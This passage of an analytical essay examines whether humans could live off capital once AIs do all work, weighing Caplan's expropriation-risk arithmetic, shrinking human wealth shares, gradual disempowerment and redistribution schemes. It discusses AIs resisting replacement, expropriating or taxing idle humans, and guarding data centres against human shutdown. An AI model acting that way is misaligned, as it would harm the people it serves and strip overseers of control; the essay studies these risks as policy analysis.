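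Training offers a simpler explanation than Starlight's for why newer models mind replacement less. Anthropic says that preventing models from misbehaving to avoid replacement partly involves training them to see such situations more positively. Any developer has good reason to do this, since an AI that dreads replacement may resist it. An AI that has learned not to care what happens after its replacement is the third AI in the table. It would be easier to switch off, but it would have no selfish reason to protect idle owners.

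## How long could human retirement last?

A woman who retires at 65 usually needs support for two or three decades. If AIs did all the work, humans would need support indefinitely, and their children would never earn wages to save from. Dangers too small to worry a retiree could eventually ruin humanity, and so could prices that rose slightly faster than human incomes.

### Half a percent per generation

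Bryan Caplan raised the problem of repeated risk in his June 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em*. Ems would live through millennia in a single human year, so many generations of ems would each have an opportunity to seize what humans owned. Caplan concluded that if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of doing so, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent.

He doesn't show his working, but the figure matches 100 em generations a year:

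1 − 0.995^100 = 39.4 percent

The calculation assumes that every generation is equally dangerous and that one generation's restraint is no evidence of how the next will behave. On those assumptions, humans would have a 37 percent chance of keeping their property for two years and less than a 1 percent chance of keeping it for ten. A retiree who faced the same danger from each generation of human workers would be at little risk, because one generation of workers lasts about as long as her retirement.

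The figure of 100 generations a year is questionable, because Hanson's typical em would run a thousand times faster than a human, so each generation would last only ten subjective years. Generations of 30 subjective years would mean about 33 a year, which would lower the yearly chance of a seizure to 15 percent. But 0.5 percent is a low estimate of the chance of a seizure in 30 years. It implies one seizure every 6,000 years, which is longer than written records have existed, and governments have expropriated large groups far more often than that.

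Ordinary AIs might turn over more slowly. If a new generation of models replaced the last one every year, the same 0.5 percent would add up to 14 percent over a 30-year retirement and 39.4 percent over a century.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had offered a hope with few guarantees, but he didn't dispute the arithmetic. Caplan responded at Econlib that guarantees were beside the point, because his argument implied that humans were "likely to be wiped out" one year in. He asked Hanson what was wrong with the argument. He also accused Hanson of routinely presenting the em era favourably and then, when challenged, insisting that he was only describing it.

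Caplan overstates his result in his rejoinder. A 39 percent chance of expropriation is less than even, and ems could take people's property without killing them. If the em era lasted two years, though, the chance would be 63 percent, so Hanson's hope looks unlikely to be met unless one of Caplan's assumptions is wrong.

### If the danger fades

Constant risk is the easiest of those assumptions to doubt. In his second reply to Chalmers on Overcoming Bias, Hanson recommends strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, which would let older generations save for later and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. If courts enforced such contracts simply and consistently, he thinks, the practice would become so entrenched that later generations would be afraid to break it. If he is right, the risk would be highest in the first generations and fall after that.

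The table starts from Caplan's 0.5 percent and 100 generations a year, and gives the chance that humans have lost their property by then:

| Risk in each generation | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Falls by 1% each generation | 27.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Falls by 5% each generation | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Falls by 5% each generation, but never below 0.05% | 11.1% | 15.4% | 43.3% |

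If the risk kept falling by 5 percent per generation, humans would have about a 90 percent chance of keeping their property forever. But if some small danger of war or revolution never went away, as in the last row, humans would eventually lose everything. Hanson accepts that enforcing contracts wouldn't work in every scenario.

Generations might also resemble one another. Suppose ems are equally likely to be a kind that never robs humans or a kind with a 1 percent chance of doing so in each generation. The first generation still poses a 0.5 percent risk, but the chance of expropriation is 32 percent in the first year, and the total chance can never exceed 50 percent. A long period without expropriation would then be good evidence that the ems were the safe kind.

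### Ruin by legal means

A reader of Hanson's post imagined how AIs could ruin humans without breaking any contract. Oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, so 100 trillion AIs might vote to remove it from the atmosphere. Ten billion humans would have only 0.01 percent of the votes. The AIs would subsidise oxygen for life for everyone already alive, but people born later would have to buy it at the market price, and humanity would die out if they couldn't afford it.

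A land tax high enough to drive out human owners could do something similar, and AIs could tax matter the same way. An adult's body contains roughly 13 kilograms of carbon, and she would owe tax on her own body if the tax were based on what AIs could make from that carbon. Some critics of the retiree comparison expect AIs to set taxes this way on purpose, because AIs would have more resources if idle owners couldn't afford to keep any. Inflation could also wipe out savings held in money or bonds, as it did in Germany and Russia.

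One reply is that humans could buy index funds, which hold shares in every company on a list. The funds would grow with the economy, and their owners wouldn't have to produce anything. The owners could comfortably pay a land tax as long as it rose more slowly than their funds. AIs might also hesitate to tax idle owners out of existence if other AIs could later do the same to them.

This reply assumes that a fund can track the whole economy, which the blogger Beren doubts in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. During a big economic change, new companies get most of the growth, while index funds mostly hold established ones. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Small investors usually can't buy into private firms while they are growing fastest.

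### A shrinking share

Even a perfect index fund would not preserve the human share of the economy if humans lived off it. Suppose everyone's investments return 5 percent a year. AIs reinvest everything, while humans spend 3 percent of their wealth each year. Human wealth then halves relative to AI wealth about every 23 years. If humans start with 10 percent of all wealth, they would have about 0.5 percent after a century.

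They are also about six times as rich as when they started, because their own wealth has grown by nearly 2 percent a year. Any return above about 3.1 percent would make them richer over time. A falling share doesn't have to make anyone poor, at least as long as the things people need don't become more expensive.

Frugal humans could stop the decline in their share. Suppose a woman with $1 million spends a fixed $30,000 a year instead of 3 percent of a growing fortune. Her spending becomes a smaller fraction of her fund as it grows, so her share eventually levels off at 40 percent of what it was originally. With returns of 30 percent a year, it would level off at 90 percent.

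Rising land rents could undo this. Suppose $5,000 of her yearly spending goes on land, including the fields that grow her food. If land rents rise by 5 percent a year along with the economy, while other prices stay the same, her money runs out after about 100 years. That is long enough for her own retirement, but it leaves nothing for her great-grandchildren. If she owned the land, she would avoid the rising rent, but she could still face a tax that rose with it.

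Rents would rise that fast even if landowners' share of the economy's income stayed constant, because the amount of land hardly changes. Trammell estimates that about 5 percent of income goes to natural resources of all kinds, and he sees few signs of a rise. He thinks this share may stay low for a long time, but would presumably approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. For now, the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

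Humans could also fall behind if AIs invested better, as Ian Turner suggested to Barnett under Kulveit's post. If AIs earned 6 percent and humans 5 percent, human wealth would halve relative to AI wealth every 73 years even if humans spent nothing. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an opposing argument that if everyone got equally good advice from AIs, they would all earn the same return and today's inequality would never change.

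But equal returns keep people's shares constant only if everyone saves at the same rate. Trammell expects almost everything to end up with those who start out richest, save the most and invest for the very long run. He is writing about humans, but an AI whose only living expense is electricity could probably outsave any of them. One of Kulveit's co-authors commented under the essay that AIs would more likely own the capital in the end, with the human share falling to roughly zero.

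In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka describe a "dual" economy in which AIs own some of the machines and respect human ownership of the rest. Humans and AIs both build up capital, but the AI economy grows faster, so the human share gradually vanishes. They also warn that two economies on one planet may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, after which AIs might disregard human property.

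### Governments that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems can't run without them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has some reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. That reason gets a little weaker each time an AI replaces one of them.

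Humans could lose ground only relative to AIs, living well while controlling less and less. They could also become worse off in absolute terms, if AIs bid up the price of land and energy until people couldn't afford to live. Redistribution is an obvious remedy, but it would make people more dependent on a state that was ceasing to need them.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil has less need of productive citizens, and one funded by taxes on AI firms would be in a similar position. The paper goes too far in claiming that most people in such countries, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty, since both governments have spent heavily on their citizens. But their rulers live among those citizens, recruit soldiers from them and have to worry about revolts. A government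 run by AIs might have none of these reasons to share its income.

Trammell is more hopeful about democracy. He argues that people can have power because they can destroy things, even if nobody needs their work. A society could deliberately preserve some of this power, much as people started going to the gym when their jobs stopped keeping them fit. His example of destructive power is biological weapons, which he hopes would be enough to give people a say without devastating the world.

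The co-author who commented on the essay points out that such weapons mostly threaten humans and would matter less to a state that ran on machines. If the weapons did threaten the state, it would have a strong motive to reduce the number of people at large, perhaps by keeping a smaller population as brains in vats. The co-author seems right about biological weapons. People might have more success if they could cut off power or cooling to data centres, though AIs would presumably guard against that too.

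Other critics doubt that the gradual story differs much from the usual fear of hostile AIs. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that these paths still require misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that don't want what their developers or users intend. If the AIs running a ministry really served the public, they could warn people that they were losing control and help them regain it. One of Kulveit's co-authors, replying to such objections under Kulveit's post, wrote that he could imagine quite serious disempowerment even if none of the assumptions in question fully held.

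Well-meaning AIs might sideline humans by accident. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which unionised robots pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to the people who created them. The robots soon become the main producers and consumers, and eventually most of the voters. Humans lose nearly all their influence without anyone needing to hate them. But generous robots would probably go on supporting humans, so the objection is stronger against the claim that people would end up destitute than against the claim that they would lose power.

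*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. An interruption could postpone human retirement by decades, but it would not make retirement any safer once AIs did all the work.

### Aristocrats who stayed rich

Beren compares idle humans to the European aristocracy. Before the industrial revolution, landowners held almost all the capital and controlled politics. They could have financed the factories and railways and owned the new economy too. Instead, they became minor players or irrelevant within 100 to 200 years.

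Beren thinks landowners failed partly because they didn't understand the new businesses. A landlord knew almost exactly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly everything the tenant had to spare. He had no idea what a cotton mill would earn on the same land, so the mill owner kept most of the profit and used it to build another mill. Human investors would know even less about AI-run firms, and AIs could keep whatever the investors failed to collect.

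If only 1 percent of the new wealth in each round of growth went to newcomers, the original owners' share would still halve after 69 rounds. Beren suspects that incumbents get less than half of the new value. If they got exactly half, their share would fall to about 3 percent after five rounds, and faster growth would shorten the rounds.

Barnett uses the same picture in his reply to Kulveit but draws a more optimistic conclusion. The new wealth mostly didn't come at the aristocrats' expense, so he thinks humans could also lose power to AIs and still live better than before. He also thinks AIs may deserve moral consideration, so a world in which they flourished could be good even if humans no longer ran it.

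Beren largely agrees about living standards. A minor rich person with a house in the country probably lives better today than a powerful lord did several hundred years ago. The main disagreement is about whether losing control matters if people stay comfortable.

It is not clear how many aristocrats stayed comfortable. One reader of Beren's post observed that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answered that people notice the families who survived, and listed the French royals, Native American chiefs and the Qing dynasty among those who fared worse. A third pointed out that Britain had only a few hundred peers, while Europe had 3 or 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, about 2 percent of its population. Few of their descendants can be living on rents from land. Nobody in the discussion had figures for what became of the rest.

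British aristocrats did comparatively well, but they show how rentiers can lose wealth legally. In 1894 Parliament introduced an estate duty, which took up to 8 percent of the largest fortunes when their owners died. By 1949, after Parliament had extended the vote to nearly all adults, the top rate was 80 percent. Many families sold land and houses to pay it. They were still citizens, and their children could become bankers or civil servants, whereas retired humans who lost their wealth to taxes in an AI economy would have no careers to fall back on.

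Humans might keep their share of wealth for longer than the aristocracy did. Industrialists and workers built up wealth from profits and wages. If AIs competed with endless copies of themselves, their wages might barely cover the cost of running them, as Hanson expects of ems, and they would save little. Human owners would then keep their share for much longer, at least until some AIs found a way to earn more than they cost.

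### Shares for people who own nothing

These arguments about preserving wealth do not help people who have none. According to Trammell, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and 42 percent own no shares. The richest 1 percent own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Many people of modest means own little besides a house. Trammell thinks houses would gain little value from automation, because much of their value comes from an ageing building or from being close to other people.

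Trammell uses the Gini coefficient to estimate how unequal incomes would become. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. It is currently 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. With full automation, he thinks it could settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Anyone who squandered an inheritance would have almost no way to recover, and neither would their descendants.

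*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares two main remedies. Governments could tax capital and pay everyone a basic income, or they could give everyone "universal basic capital", a stake in the machines that pays a share of the profits. If tax rates and stakes were large enough, both could distribute income in much the same way. But in a fast-growing economy the stake would grow automatically, while a basic income that stayed at $1,000 a month would soon be trivial. Governments would have to keep raising it, and rich owners would have a strong reason to lobby against each increase.

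People could not sell or accumulate these stakes under such a scheme. Otherwise some would sell theirs, perhaps to pay a debt, and end up with nothing again. Trammell suggests that governments might similarly have to limit how fast people could spend their assets, as they already do when they stop young workers from withdrawing their state pensions. He also proposes taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, so that every child would start with something.

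A basic income could run out of funds if it depends on a tax on AI software. The 2026 paper on token taxes proposes that governments tax the use of AI models by the token, a small chunk of text that a model processes, before governments lose the incentive to help their citizens. Growiec and colleagues agree that such a tax could reduce inequality in the short run. But they expect AI software eventually to become so plentiful that almost all income goes to the owners of scarce hardware, such as chips and robots. A tax on software would then raise very little.

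Capital can also move to countries that don't tax it. Trammell imagines an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she sends all new investment to the other country and earns 5 percent a year, it takes about a decade before the other country has twice as much of her capital. At 100 percent, it takes one year. He therefore thinks a tax on capital would need international agreement, which fast growth would make harder to reach. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal to base each company's contribution to a citizens' fund on its sales in the country, so that moving factories abroad wouldn't reduce the contribution.

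Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites this as a precedent for giving citizens a permanent return on shared wealth, but the dividend has been less secure than the fund. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Residents had no individual shares in the fund to defend in court, so their payments depended on the politicians who set the budget.

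Most of these proposals would redistribute wealth among humans, which would protect the poor but not stop the human share of wealth from shrinking. Stopping that would require a transfer from AIs. In the earlier example, where humans own 10 percent of all wealth and spend 3 percent of it a year, an annual levy of 0.3 percent on AI wealth would hold the human share steady. If humans owned 1 percent, a levy of 0.03 percent would be enough. AIs could easily afford this, but someone would have to collect it every year for as long as there were humans to support.
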